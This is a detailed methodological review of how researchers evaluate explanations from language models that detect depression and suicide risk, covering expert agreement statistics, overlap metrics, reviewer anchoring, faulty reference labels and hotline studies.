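Much of WT5's seemingly decisive lead over GPT-3.5 may come from how the posts were marked. GPT-3.5 had a token F1 of 0.45 on BDI-Sen and 0.11 on PsySym, even though it recognised all 151 positive posts in the PsySym test. It probably often quoted a symptomatic sentence other than the one that annotators had happened to mark. Misquotation can't explain the drop, since only 1.5% of its explanations in the combined test departed from the wording of the post.

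WT5 had 886 positive training posts to learn from about what marked sentences were like. Its token F1 on the PsySym test posts, 0.47 after training on PsySym and 0.10 after training on BDI-Sen, suggests how much this helped. No expert judged the explanations it produced after training on BDI-Sen, so it is unclear whether they were worse or just different.

### What the three experts decided

The experts judged only WT5's explanations from the combined test. Each expert received a spreadsheet with posts in one column and explanations in the next, and marked each explanation 1 for relevant or 0 for not relevant. If the model had quoted several passages from a post, one relevant passage was enough for a 1. Bao, Pérez and Parapar (2023) print the instructions in the preprint of *Explainable Depression Symptom Detection in Social Media*.

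The instructions give two different standards for relevance. They first describe a relevant explanation as one that provides information about the individual's state, but later define a non-relevant one as failing to address any topic related to a symptom, or as uninformative about the post. In one case, a writer could not avoid thoughts about someone's death after reading about emergency workers. The experts rejected the passage because it gave no information about suicidal thoughts in the writer, but a judge who followed the later wording could have accepted it because it is close to that topic.

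The three experts accepted 73%, 53% and 77% of the 209 explanations. Of these explanations, 86 were accepted by all three experts, 68 by exactly two, 30 by only one and 25 by none.

Pairs of experts agreed on 76%, 66% and 65% of the explanations, an average of 69%. Bao and colleagues describe this as in line with similar studies, but they don't correct it for chance. Judges who each accept about two-thirds of the explanations would agree on 56% of them by chance, and the published counts give a Fleiss' kappa of only about 0.29. The results therefore depend heavily on the choice of judge, and the strictest expert judged barely half of the explanations relevant.

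Silvia López-Larrosa, one of the three evaluators thanked in the preprint, also co-authored BDI-Sen. This makes the verdicts a slightly less independent check on a model trained partly on that dataset, though it is no reason to distrust them.

### Why the two kinds of score can disagree

| Measure for WT5 | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1 | Words shared with the marked passages, in order | 0.57 |
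| Token F1 | Words shared with the marked passages | 0.50 |
| Average expert | Relevant to a depressive symptom or not | 68% |
| At least two experts | The same | 74% |
| All three experts | The same | 41% |

An average ROUGE-L of 0.57 measures how much the explanations overlap with the reference text, not the percentage that were right. It could come from explanations that all overlap by about half, or from a mixture of perfect matches and complete misses. Posts with a single marked sentence probably produce more of these all-or-nothing scores.

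The invented post about sleeplessness and the shower shows how a good explanation can score zero. Suppose annotators had considered only its first sentence, "Third week of barely sleeping", and marked it, and a model had quoted "getting to the shower felt like too much". The two passages share no words, so all three automatic scores would be 0. An expert would very likely accept the quotation as evidence of low energy, and the psychologist who read the whole post did mark that passage.

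The opposite error occurs when a quotation leaves out a negation. A post might contain the sentence "I don't feel guilty about leaving my job", which PsySym's rules allow annotators to mark as relevant to guilt. If they mark the whole sentence and the model quotes only "feel guilty about leaving my job", all six quoted words are among the eight marked words. Precision is then 1, recall is 0.75, and token F1 and ROUGE-L are both 0.86. An expert who compares the quotation with the post should reject it, because it turns a denial of guilt into an admission.

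Experts could reject an explanation even if it quoted the full sentence and matched the reference perfectly, because Bao and colleagues wanted evidence that a symptom was present, and this sentence suggests that it was absent. In PsySym, 13.75% of the judgements about whether a symptom was present were "uncertain", a label that also covers denials and recoveries. Some of the 55 explanations that most experts rejected may therefore have been exact copies of marked sentences.

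Bao and colleagues had an overlap score and three verdicts for each explanation, but they do not report how the scores relate to the verdicts. A simple start would have been to compare the average overlap of the 154 accepted explanations with that of the 55 rejected ones. Because the experts saw only WT5's output, the study can't show whether they would also have preferred it to GPT-3.5's.

*Towards Interpretable Mental Health Analysis with Large Language Models* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) compared automatic scores with human ratings of 163 explanations written by language models. Three PhD students rated each explanation for fluency, reliability, completeness and overall quality, and a PhD student in quantitative psychology checked the ratings. Even the best automatic measures correlated only moderately with these ratings. The paper doesn't describe any of the raters as a clinician,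 so the result is only indirect evidence of how clinicians would judge the explanations.

Bao's group later stopped using BLEU and ROUGE for freely written explanations because, they argued, these scores penalise clinically valid paraphrases. For *ReDSM5* (Bao, Pérez and Parapar, 2025), a licensed psychologist wrote a short reason for each symptom label in a newer dataset of 1,484 posts, and the group compared a language model's reasons with the psychologist's. Similarity of meaning averaged 0.78, and a second language model gave the explanations an average of 0.62 out of 1 for accuracy, coverage and clarity. The group concluded that the explanations are "clinically adequate in most cases". However, no clinician rated the generated explanations, and the 0.78 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two reasons written for different posts would be.

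### Explanations only for positive posts

Bao and colleagues had the models explain only positive labels. They argue that positive cases matter more to clinicians, and that a quotation can't show the absence of symptoms, so the explanation for a negative post would be a stock sentence. This is reasonable for the controls, but it leaves a clinician with nothing to check when the model misses someone. WT5 missed 14 of the 223 positive posts, and Bao and colleagues consider such misses far more serious than false alarms.

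The human test was narrower still, because the experts apparently saw no explanations from WT5's false alarms. They judged 209 explanations, which is also the number of positive posts that WT5 labelled correctly. Its accuracy of 0.95 on 1,335 posts implies roughly 45 to 60 false alarms, each presumably with a quotation attached, and a clinician using the system would see those too. If experts rejected all of them, the share of explanations accepted by a majority would fall from 74% to about 59%.

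Explanations for wrong labels are also where clinicians most need help, because a persuasive quotation might hide a mistake that a poor one might reveal. To analyse errors, Yang and colleagues included 42 posts that ChatGPT had misclassified.

### Training the judges together

Before the experts began, Bao and colleagues held training sessions in which the three discussed the criteria and agreed on examples of relevant and irrelevant explanations. Without shared criteria, one judge may accept any mention of sleep while another requires evidence that the writer sleeps badly. Their disagreement would then come more from how they understood the question than from the quality of the explanations.

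*DepreSym* (Pérez, Fernández-Pichel and colleagues, 2025), a related project with some of the same authors, reports agreement before and after such a discussion. A psychologist and two computer scientists labelled sentences for three symptoms, with a median kappa of 0.38. After a joint briefing they labelled the same sentences again, and the median rose to 0.55. Some of the increase may have occurred because the annotators had already seen the sentences and could no longer answer "undecided". But the median for all 21 symptoms was 0.58, which suggests that the better agreement carried over to new sentences.

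However, the judges' agreement partly reflects what they agreed on beforehand. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) measured how much instructions alone can affect agreement. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups, which all labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa was 0.20 in the group asked for a personal opinion, 0.15 in the group given a short definition, and 0.78 in the group given detailed guidelines. The detailed guidelines evidently led people to apply one standard, but the high kappa does not show that they privately agreed with it.

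Agreement among trained experts shows that they can apply the researchers' definition of relevance consistently, but not that clinicians who had never met would accept the same explanations. For WT5, agreement was low even after training, so unprepared clinicians would probably have agreed less. Bao and colleagues give no agreement figure from before the training sessions. If researchers collected verdicts on a first batch before any discussion and published them, they could keep the benefits of training and still show how much the experts disagreed at first.

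### Shortest passages and named symptoms

The 2025 dataset from Bolegave and Bhattacharya avoids two weaknesses of the material that Bao and colleagues used. Its licensed annotators could mark short passages anywhere in a post, so the reference highlights do not depend on one sentence preselected by software. They also named the symptoms, using categories based on DSM-5, the standard diagnostic manual. (Three of the 12 categories, hopelessness, social withdrawal and sensitivity to rejection, are not among the nine symptoms that DSM-5 lists for depression.)

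The 1,017 posts average about 91 words and 2.4 symptoms. Suicidal thoughts or self-harm appear in 56.5% of them and depressed mood in 55.8%, but changes in appetite appear in only 3.4%. Bolegave and Bhattacharya acknowledge that the marks are subjective, but they do not report how many annotators there were or how well the annotators agreed.

They prompted three language models to explain the posts and scored the explanations on three measures. Span recall is the share of marked passages that appear in the explanation, allowing small differences in wording. Symptom F1 uses keyword matching to find the symptoms mentioned in the explanation and compares them with the experts' list. GPT-4.1 rated each explanation's coherence from 1 to 5. The combined score weights span recall at 0.3, symptom F1 at 0.4 and coherence at 0.3.

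| Model | Examples in the prompt | Span recall | Symptom F1 | Coherence (of 5) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 0.618 | 0.546 | 4.932 | 0.700 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None | 0.464 | 0.588 | 4.936 | 0.671 |
| GPT-4.1 | Four | 0.578 | 0.587 | 4.987 | 0.707 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Four | 0.569 | 0.626 | 4.934 | 0.717 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Four | 0.454 | 0.592 | 4.952 | 0.670 |

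Coherence adds about 0.30 to every combined score, so it raises the totals but does little to distinguish the models. If it were dropped and the other two weights were scaled up in proportion, Gemini's score would fall from 0.72 to 0.60. GPT-4.1 also graded its own explanations along with those of the other models.

The remaining two measures rank the models differently. GPT-4.1 without examples has the best span recall and the worst symptom F1. Bolegave and Bhattacharya suggest that examples narrow what a model quotes, and note that explanations written without examples were often longer. Longer explanations can raise span recall. In one of their published cases, the experts marked five passages totalling 31 words in a 72-word post. GPT-4.1 quoted 65 words, including all five passages, so its span recall is 1, while its token F1 would be 0.65.

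In the same case, GPT-4.1 took the writer's remark about barely being able to function as a sign of fatigue and loss of interest, but the experts listed neither symptom. They listed difficulty concentrating, which GPT-4.1 left out. GPT-4.1 named six symptoms and the experts named five, with four in common, which gives a symptom F1 of 0.73. The model had quoted every passage that the experts considered important, but its list of symptoms still differed from theirs. None of Bao and colleagues' automatic scores could have detected this difference, because their models never named symptoms.

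Keyword matching can also mishandle negation. An explanation that rules out insomnia may still count as a mention of sleep problems, an error that a clinician reading it would notice. Bolegave and Bhattacharya had clinical experts review outputs when choosing between prompts, but they don't publish the experts' verdicts, and no clinician rated the final explanations.

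## Psychiatrists review a depression model's confident errors

In *DepressLLM*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2025) had two psychiatrists judge a depression model's output. They reviewed only 16 cases, and in all of them the model had confidently contradicted the person's own PHQ-9 score. Both psychiatrists sided with the model in 12 cases, and they disagreed with each other on the other four.

The model reads transcripts in which people recall one joyful memory and one painful one, speaking for at least three minutes about each. Moon and colleagues fine-tuned several language models on 80% of the 3,699 transcripts they collected at two South Korean hospitals. The model predicts a PHQ-9 score from 0 to 27. In the version the psychiatrists reviewed, it then writes a short explanation and lists the words or phrases that influenced its decision. The model therefore writes the explanation for a prediction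 it has already made. Moon and colleagues do not report a deletion test of the listed phrases.

The model's confidence is 2 × |P − 0.5|, where P is the total probability it gives to scores of 5 or more, the scores counted as depression. A confidence of at least 0.95 therefore means that the model puts the chance of depression at 97.5% or more, or at 2.5% or less.

In 12 of the 16 cases, the model predicted depression but the person had scored below 5. In the other four, it predicted no depression but the person had scored 5 or more. Six of the 16 people had scored 4 or 5, so a one-point change in their score would have made the model's prediction correct.

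### Two kappas from the same verdicts

The psychiatrists' agreement looks quite different depending on which question their verdicts are taken to answer.

| Question | Both yes | Only A yes | Only B yes | Both no | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the model right? | 12 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 75% | −0.14 |
| Is the speaker depressed? | 10 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 75% | 0.38 |

On the first question, each psychiatrist sided with the model in 14 of 16 cases, and the two agreed with each other in 12, or 0.75. Chance agreement is (14/16)² + (2/16)², or 0.781, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.781) / (1 − 0.781), or −0.14. If one psychiatrist had dissented in three of the four split cases and the other in one, kappa would have been −0.10. If the same psychiatrist had dissented in all four, chance agreement would have been 0.75 and kappa 0. No division of the split cases gives a positive kappa, because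 that requires the two raters to share at least one verdict of each kind, and these psychiatrists never both disagreed with the model.

This is the prevalence effect again, and it doesn't show that the psychiatrists judged at random. If both had rejected one of the four cases they split on, kappa would have been 0.29. The absence of joint rejections is equally weak evidence in the model's favour, because two people who each rejected two of the 16 cases at random would have no rejections in common 76% of the time.

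In all four split cases, psychiatrist A called the speaker normal and psychiatrist B found depression. They also graded severity as normal, mild, moderate or severe. B gave the higher grade in 11 cases and the same grade in the other five. If each were equally likely to be the stricter when they differed, all 11 differences would go in the same direction about once in a thousand times. The psychiatrists apparently ranked the speakers in a broadly similar way but disagreed about how much distress amounts to depression. Each agreed with the model in two of the four split cases, which hides this disagreement because it depends only on what the model happened to predict.

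The count of 12 also depends on the cutoff. Both psychiatrists rated one speaker's depression as moderate, which counts as agreeing with the model even though it had predicted a score of 24, close to the maximum. Moon and colleagues also report the model's accuracy at a stricter cutoff of 10, the usual PHQ-9 boundary between mild and moderate depression. If the psychiatrists used "mild" in that sense, both agree with the model on only 9 of the 16 cases at this cutoff, and both disagree with it on two.

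### What the psychiatrists criticised

Moon and colleagues write that the psychiatrists found most of the explanations clinically appropriate, but they give no count. The recorded verdicts concern the speaker's condition, and the explanations are discussed only in condensed comments. Even in the 12 cases where both psychiatrists agreed with the model, eight of the comments qualify their approval.

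Several of the psychiatrists' comments concern time. One speaker described a period of weight loss and exhaustion but was now in treatment and "improving a lot". The model listed both the old symptoms and the improvement among its significant phrases and predicted a score of 10. The comment on this case says that the prediction is acceptable but that the key words should take account of when things happened. Another comment says that the model overemphasised past events.

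The psychiatrists disagreed most sharply over protective factors, such as support from other people. A speaker with panic attacks had once thought of falling to their death. Psychiatrist A rated this person normal, while Psychiatrist B rated them severely depressed. A objected that the model had mistaken past symptoms for current ones and missed signs of resilience. The model's explanation did mention faith, family support and counselling, so A's objection may really have been that these factors had too little effect on the prediction.

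The model also had trouble telling illness from ordinary emotion. When a mother spoke about her son, who had died fifteen years earlier, the model listed her expressions of grief as signs of depression. Both psychiatrists judged her depressed, but according to the comment, anyone would use distressing words about a dead child, and the model seemed to have given them too much weight. In one case where the psychiatrists disagreed, psychiatrist A thought the model had mistaken a reserved person's habit of coping alone for a symptom.

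According to the comments, the model should have been less confident in four of the 12 agreed cases, usually because the transcript revealed little about the speaker's present mood. In a fifth case, it should have reported that it lacked information. Even a relevant highlight can fail to show a reader that information is missing, because it marks only what the speaker said.

### Reviewers who knew the model

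The two psychiatrists, Min Jhon and Ju-Wan Kim, reviewed the cases independently of each other, but they were not independent of the model. Both are among the paper's authors. They designed the study and wrote the first draft with Moon, and they were responsible for collecting the data.

The paper does not say whether the psychiatrists recorded their own verdicts before they saw the model's. They certainly saw its output, because their task was to assess whether its predictions matched their clinical judgement, and they commented on its reasoning. If they saw it first, it may have anchored them, meaning that they started from the model's answer and adjusted too little.

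*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) shows how strong this effect can be. Five annotators labelling quotations all agreed on 8% of them when they worked without help, and on 38% when the interface had already highlighted GPT-4's suggested labels. Someone who saw only the second figure might think the guidelines were clear.

Medical training does not remove the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40% when it did not. Part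 of that gap may arise because cases the software gets wrong are also harder for people.

A simple precaution is to collect the human verdict first. The annotators for *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study that labels speakers' attributes in several languages, saw the model's output only after making their initial judgements, which the researchers kept on record. The output still helped the annotators find examples they had overlooked. With such a record for the 16 transcripts, Moon and colleagues could have shown whether either psychiatrist changed a verdict after reading the model's explanation.

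### Why errors alone cannot give a success rate

The result of 12 out of 16 is not a 75% success rate, and it does not justify adding the 12 cases to the model's correct predictions. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, warns against the second practice, called discrepant resolution, in its statistical guidance on diagnostic tests. In discrepant resolution, a third judge reviews only the cases where a new test and an imperfect reference disagree, and the researchers then revise the results. Nobody examines the cases where the test and reference agree, although both may be wrong.

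Suppose the model made 100 confident predictions, of which 84 matched the PHQ-9 and 16 contradicted it. If the 12 cases that both psychiatrists decided in the model's favour are counted as correct, its accuracy rises from 84% to 96%. But if the psychiatrists had also read the other 84 transcripts and rejected the model's verdict on ten of them, its accuracy would be 86%. Reviewing the errors alone can only raise the measured accuracy. The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate accuracy from the disagreements alone, and says that whoever reviews them must also examine at least some of the cases where the test and reference agree.

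The same holds for explanations. Nobody reviewed the explanations for correct predictions, though a correct prediction can come with a poor explanation, such as one that cites grief from long ago in someone who is depressed now. The review also left out errors the model made with less confidence, which were far more common. Across all confidence levels, the model misclassified 27% of the 740 people in the test set.

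Moon and colleagues present the review as an analysis of high-confidence errors, and it is useful as one. The sixteen cases show that the model confuses past with present and is overconfident when a transcript contains little information, but they are too few to support the paper's further claim that the review reinforces the "trustworthiness of the model's outputs".

### Faulty labels for loss of interest

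Moon and colleagues suspect that the questionnaire was wrong in many of these cases. The evidence of faulty reference labels is much firmer for PRIMATE, the Reddit dataset that Dalal and colleagues used. Gupta, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) created the dataset in *Learning to Automate Follow-up Question Generation using Process Knowledge for Depression Triage* to help software decide what to ask a person next. Each label records whether a post already answers one of the nine PHQ-9 questions.

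Gupta and colleagues' own classifier did badly on loss of interest. Its predictions correlated with the labels at 0.13 to 0.19, compared with 0.66 to 0.70 for suicidal thoughts. They concluded that the model could not learn the relevant cues, but a sample post in their paper suggests that the labels may be at fault. The annotators had marked a sentence about crying for no reason and everything feeling heavy as evidence of loss of interest, although the sentence does not mention it.

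Milintsevich and colleagues found that larger language models did no better on this symptom than a small one, and so they turned to the labels. The original labels had the symptom present in 81 of the 170 posts that Sirts, the psychology intern, relabelled. According to Milintsevich (2024), in *Estimation of Depression Level from Text*, Sirts found it mentioned in 38 and clearly shown in 12. The published precision and recall make it possible to work out how the two sets of labels overlap:

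| Original label | Sirts: mentioned | Sirts: not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 22 | 59 |
| Absent | 16 | 73 |

Sirts found no trace of the symptom in 59 of the 81 posts labelled positive, and only 7 showed it clearly. The original label was positive for 58% of the posts that mention loss of interest and for 45% of those that don't, so it is a very weak indicator of whether the symptom is there, which is why kappa was only 0.09.

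The focus on posts the classifier got wrong can explain only part of this, because the 170 posts came from a random set of 200. Even if Sirts had agreed with the original label on all 30 remaining posts, kappa could not have exceeded 0.28.

Relying on a single reader is a more serious weakness. Sirts is an author of the paper, which does not report whether Sirts could see the original labels while relabelling. For the ReDSM5 dataset, Bao and colleagues displayed the older labels next to each post as non-binding cues, which could anchor a reader much as a model's answer does. Sirts also worked from a description in a different questionnaire, the Montgomery–Åsberg scale, and loss of interest is hard to define, so some of the 59 disagreements may reflect different definitions. But Sirts's labels and supporting quotations are public as tartuNLP's *reddit-anhedonia*, so a second clinician with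 access to PRIMATE could check them.

The relabelling also meets the FDA's condition, which the psychiatrists' review does not. An error on any symptom was enough for a post to be included, so Sirts also read the roughly 99 of the 170 posts in which the classifier and the original label agreed about loss of interest. The result was less favourable to the model, whose F1 for loss of interest was 0.58 against the original labels but 0.42 against Sirts's more lenient ones. Part of its apparent success came from having learned to reproduce mistakes in the original labels.

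The effect on highlights is worse than a lower score, because a system that has to justify the label "loss of interest" for one of those 59 posts has no correct passage to mark. A clinician would be right to reject its highlight, even if the highlight faithfully shows what the classifier relied on.

### Labels for a text and scores for a person

Another reader can check a PRIMATE label against the post it describes, but a PHQ-9 score covers a person's last two weeks, and nobody can refute it by reading that person's account of the best and worst moments of their life. The bereaved mother, who scored 2, may have underreported her symptoms, or she may grieve deeply when asked about her son but have had an otherwise tolerable two weeks. The speaker who was "improving a lot" scored 1. The comment attributes this to somatization (distress felt as bodily symptoms), but the score may have been accurate.

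The model and the two psychiatrists worked from the same transcript. All three are likely to infer depression from a transcript full of despair, so their agreement is weak evidence that the questionnaire was wrong.

Questionnaires fail some people, as the psychiatrists suggested when they cited limited emotional awareness. *Deep learning for detecting depression in individuals with and without alexithymia* compared a self-report scale with clinicians' ratings of depression. The scale's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person with depression scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, was 0.79 overall. Among people with alexithymia, who have difficulty recognising and describing their own feelings, it was 0.35, below the 0.5 expected by chance. Language models that read what participants said did better overall, at 0.83 to 0.89.

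What patients write can also be misleading. *Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide* describes two patients with clinically significant depression whom a model missed. One tried to present a positive image, and the other gave superficial answers. A psychiatrist who read only their answers might have missed the depression too.

Few datasets offer anything better to check against. In *Datasets for Depression Modeling in Social Media*, Bucur, Moldovan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 59 datasets published from 2019 to 2024. Twenty base their labels on whether users say online that they have been diagnosed, but nobody can verify these statements, and users who say nothing may also be depressed. Another 18 rely on annotators who read the text, and only six on questionnaires. Moon and colleagues at least had a score from each speaker, but a clinician would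 have had to interview the 16 people at the time to establish whether the scores or the psychiatrists were closer to the truth.

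## Crisis lines: explanations tested with experts and counsellors

In *Automating multi-label crisis detection in psychological support hotlines with pre-trained models*, Rao, Deng and colleagues (2026) used calls to a hotline in Hangzhou, China, to test whether experts rate the explanation of a wrong prediction lower than that of a right one. Moon and colleagues and Bao and colleagues could not test this, because Moon's psychiatrists saw only wrong predictions made with high confidence and Bao's experts apparently saw only correct positive predictions.

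### Ten calls of each kind

The data covers 1,057 calls from 2022 and 2023, of which 526 were high-risk and the rest were matched controls. Hotline operators, who are trained to assess suicide risk, filled in a standard log after each call. The logs supplied four yes-or-no labels: depressed mood, suicidal thoughts, a suicide plan and high risk. A call was high-risk if the caller had suicidal thoughts and either a specific plan or at least five points on a list of risk factors.

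Speech-recognition software transcribed the calls, and Rao and colleagues kept only the caller's words. This can lose information, because a "yes" means little without the operator's question. An OpenAI model then turned each transcript into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning, and a neural network predicted the four labels from those numbers. On the 2023 calls, which were not used in training, the network's F1 score for high risk was 0.80.

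A GPT model then received the transcript, the predicted labels, and instructions to find the relevant sentences and explain the prediction. Rao and colleagues chose ten calls for each combination of predicted and actual risk, 40 in all. Two experts rated every explanation from 1 to 5 on five dimensions: consistency with the label, plausibility of the reasoning, completeness and accuracy, clinical relevance, and clarity.

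| Group | Model's prediction | Operator's label | Calls | Scores on the first four dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | High risk | High risk | 10 | Higher |
| True negatives | Not high risk | Not high risk | 10 | Higher |
| False positives | High risk | Not high risk | 10 | Lower |
| False negatives | Not high risk | High risk | 10 | Lower |

Rao and colleagues call the two raters "domain experts" and "clinical experts" but do not give their professions or experience. They report high agreement between the two, but they count any two scores within one point of each other as agreement, which is generous on a five-point scale. Two raters who picked scores at random would agree 52% of the time. They would agree 78% of the time if they picked at random from only 3, 4 and 5, and always if they used only 4 and 5. A weighted kappa or an ICC would have been more informative.

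### Lower scores for wrong predictions

If experts approve 80% of a system's explanations both when its predictions are right and when they are wrong, their approval doesn't help identify errors, and a counsellor who finds an explanation convincing has no more reason to trust the prediction than before. An overall approval rate doesn't show whether this is happening, especially if most of the sampled predictions are right. Researchers can check by having experts rate explanations for equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, then comparing the two approval rates.

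In the hotline study, the experts' approval did fall when the model was wrong. Both groups of correct predictions scored consistently higher than both groups of errors on label consistency, reasoning, completeness and clinical relevance. But the experts rated clarity highly overall, and Rao and colleagues warn that GPT writes clear text even when its prediction is incorrect.

The size of the gap is less certain. Rao and colleagues chart the percentage of explanations at each score, but in the text they report only the direction of the differences, without averages or a statistical test. Each group also had only ten calls. If the experts had approved eight of ten explanations in one group and five of ten in another, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about a third of the time.

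It is also unclear how much of the warning came from the explanations. The experts had the transcripts, so they could decide for themselves that a caller was not at high risk and then mark down an explanation that argued otherwise. Rao and colleagues do not say whether the experts knew which predictions were wrong, and that knowledge alone could have lowered the scores. A supervisor who only has time to read the explanation would not have seen the transcript or know which predictions were wrong. The supervisor could still judge how clear the explanation is, but clarity scores seem to have given the least warning.

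Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested readers in roughly that position. They showed high-school graduates an AI's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems that were too hard for most of them to check. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong. There were 25 people in each condition, and the published accuracy and recall imply these rates of acceptance:

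| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61% | 53% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues call the one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative". That is slightly too harsh, since the explanations raised acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones, but they did raise both. Only the two-sided explanations lowered acceptance of wrong answers. In the hotline study, the GPT model wrote one-sided explanations because its task was to support a given label. An explanation that also listed the evidence against high risk might be more useful to an operator, though exam problems are very different from crisis calls and none of the participants in Palod and colleagues' study were clinicians.

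People may also notice errors when they have something to compare the explanation with. In a claim-checking experiment that Sun describes, participants reported using the AI's explanations 55.5% of the time when the AI was right and 48.1% when it was wrong. Some said they had caught mistakes by checking the explanation against the evidence. The difference is real but small, and these participants were also lay readers.

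### What approval would be worth on an ordinary night

Equal groups of high-risk and other calls are good for comparing explanations, but only about 1.5% of calls in 2023 were high-risk. When Rao and colleagues simulated this imbalance with 4 high-risk calls for every 270 others, the classifier still found 79% of the high-risk calls and was right about 79% of calls overall. In 274 calls, it would raise about 3 correct alerts and 58 false ones.

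Suppose that experts approve the explanations for 90% of correct alerts and only 30% of false alerts, a much clearer difference than the study establishes. In a sample of ten correct and ten false alerts, they would approve 12 explanations, 9 of them for correct alerts. Among the 274 ordinary calls, they would approve about 3 explanations for correct alerts and 17 for false ones. An alert with an approved explanation would then be correct about one time in seven, compared with one in 19 for all alerts. The explanations would therefore help operators set priorities, but most of the approved ones would be for false alerts.

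False negatives are harder to catch this way. The experts gave lower scores to explanations of why the model had rated a high-risk caller as not at high risk, and this could be a valuable warning. But about 213 of the same 274 calls would have no alert, with roughly one missed high-risk caller among them. Somebody would have to read all 213 explanations to notice the weak one.

### Reasons from a model that did not make the prediction

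As in some of the suicide-risk competition systems, one model made the prediction and another wrote the justification. The GPT model received only the transcript and the predicted labels, so its text can support the labels but doesn't show how the network reached them.

This may be why the scores fell for wrong predictions. When a transcript contains little evidence of high risk, a language model told to justify "high risk" has to overstate it, and an expert notices. A weak explanation can therefore alert the expert to an error even if it isn't faithful to the classifier. But a language model that writes more persuasively could justify the same wrong label convincingly, and the expert would lose that warning even though the classifier had not changed.

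The explanations are therefore also poor evidence of why the classifier fails. Rao and colleagues conclude that it sometimes relies too heavily on negative emotional words, mistakes passing low mood for depression and overlooks subtle expressions of distress. These faults are plausible, and the psychiatrists in the depression study complained of similar ones. But when an explanation highlights negative words, it shows what the GPT model picked out, and the classifier may have responded to something else.

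Rao and colleagues say that LIME and SHAP are difficult to apply here because an embedding cannot be turned back into words. LIME doesn't require that, because it works by deleting text and rerunning the classifier. Doing this sentence by sentence would take many extra calls to the embedding model, but the number is manageable for 40 transcripts. The results would show whether the network depended on the sentences in GPT's explanations.

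The abstract of the hotline study states that expert evaluation "confirmed the clinical applicability" of the explanations. The discussion, which is more cautious and more accurate, reports problems with logic and factual accuracy and describes the expert evaluation as a subjective pilot.

An earlier study, the 2024 workshop paper *Natural Language Explanations for Suicide Risk Classification Using Large Language Models* by Stern, Goh and colleagues, found the same kind of factual error. Four Llama 2 models and five psychology PhD students rated the suicide risk in Reddit posts and gave reasons, and the study compared their explanations. The students' agreement on the risk level was 0.612 by Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance agreement.

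The comparison used word overlap, and the largest model had the highest ROUGE-1, at 0.495 on one set of posts and 0.525 on another. The 0.495 figure is doubtful because the same model's scores for the four risk levels all lie between 0.197 and 0.271, and an average over all the posts can't exceed the highest average for any one level. The students often wrote in fragments, so Stern and colleagues attribute part of the low overlap to length and phrasing.

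In one of their examples, a short post mentions sadness, loneliness, trouble at school and "some thoughts of suicide". Two models rated the post medium risk and two rated it low risk, all with fluent explanations. One of the "low" explanations mentioned a history of cutting that does not appear in the post, and the other stated that there was no explicit mention of suicide. Word-overlap scores barely reflect such errors, since an invented or denied fact may take up only a few words, but either error could change what a counsellor does next.

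A psychology professor on the team reviewed some of the models' output and thought it gave too little weight to previous suicide attempts and too much to self-harm without suicidal intent. Measuring the output's overlap with a student's wording could not have produced this criticism.

### Combining four rankings by vote

Munz, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-mode explanations for suicide risk detection in online mental health support*, tied their explanations more closely to the classifier. They used thousands of Hebrew hotline chats and English Reddit posts. Their system highlights the messages most responsible for a prediction, then translates them into psychological risk factors. They tested the highlights, the translation and counsellors' reactions separately. The abstract gives the direction of all three results but no numbers.

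Four attribution methods produce the highlights: LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and embedding-shift relevance. Integrated Gradients moves from a blank input to the real one in small steps, adding up how strongly the output responds to each part of the text along the way. Embedding-shift relevance presumably measures how much the chat's representation changes when a message is removed.

The four sets of scores are on different scales, so averaging them would let the method with the largest numbers dominate. Munz and colleagues use Borda voting instead, which needs only rankings. In the standard version with three messages, each method gives 2 points to the message it ranks first, 1 to the second and none to the third. Consider three invented messages from one chat:

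- A: "I can't see this ever getting better"
- B: "Nobody at home would even notice"
- C: "I've decided how I'd do it"

| Method | First (2 points) | Second (1 point) | Third (0 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | C | A | B |
| LIME | C | A | B |
| Integrated Gradients | A | B | C |
| Embedding-shift relevance | B | A | C |

Message A gets 5 points, C gets 4 and B gets 3. A wins although only one method ranked it first, because no method ranked it last. Borda voting favours messages with broad support, which protects the result from one erratic method. However, a message with strong but divided support can lose. If the system displayed only the top message, the counsellor would see the hopelessness but not the plan.

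Ranks also omit the size of a difference. The vote is the same whether SHAP scored the plan at 0.60 and the hopelessness at 0.05, or at 0.31 and 0.30. The four methods are not independent either. LIME and SHAP both compare predictions made with parts of the text present or absent, so they may share mistakes, and counting both votes gives those mistakes too much weight.

A combined ranking can't be interpreted directly in terms of the classifier's output, so its faithfulness has to be tested separately. Suppose the classifier scores the risk in this chat at 0.90, and the system highlights messages A and C. If the score is still 0.87 when the classifier is given only those two messages, they are nearly sufficient for the prediction. If the score falls to 0.30 when they are deleted, the highlights are also fairly complete, because little of what drove the prediction is left. Munz and colleagues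 report that their combined method, BCombined, outperformed the baselines on sufficiency, completeness and predictive power.

Working with whole messages helps in these tests because a chat with one message missing still reads like a chat. If the prediction changes, the cause is therefore more likely to be the loss of that message than the oddness of the text. However, highlighting a whole message doesn't show which of its words mattered.

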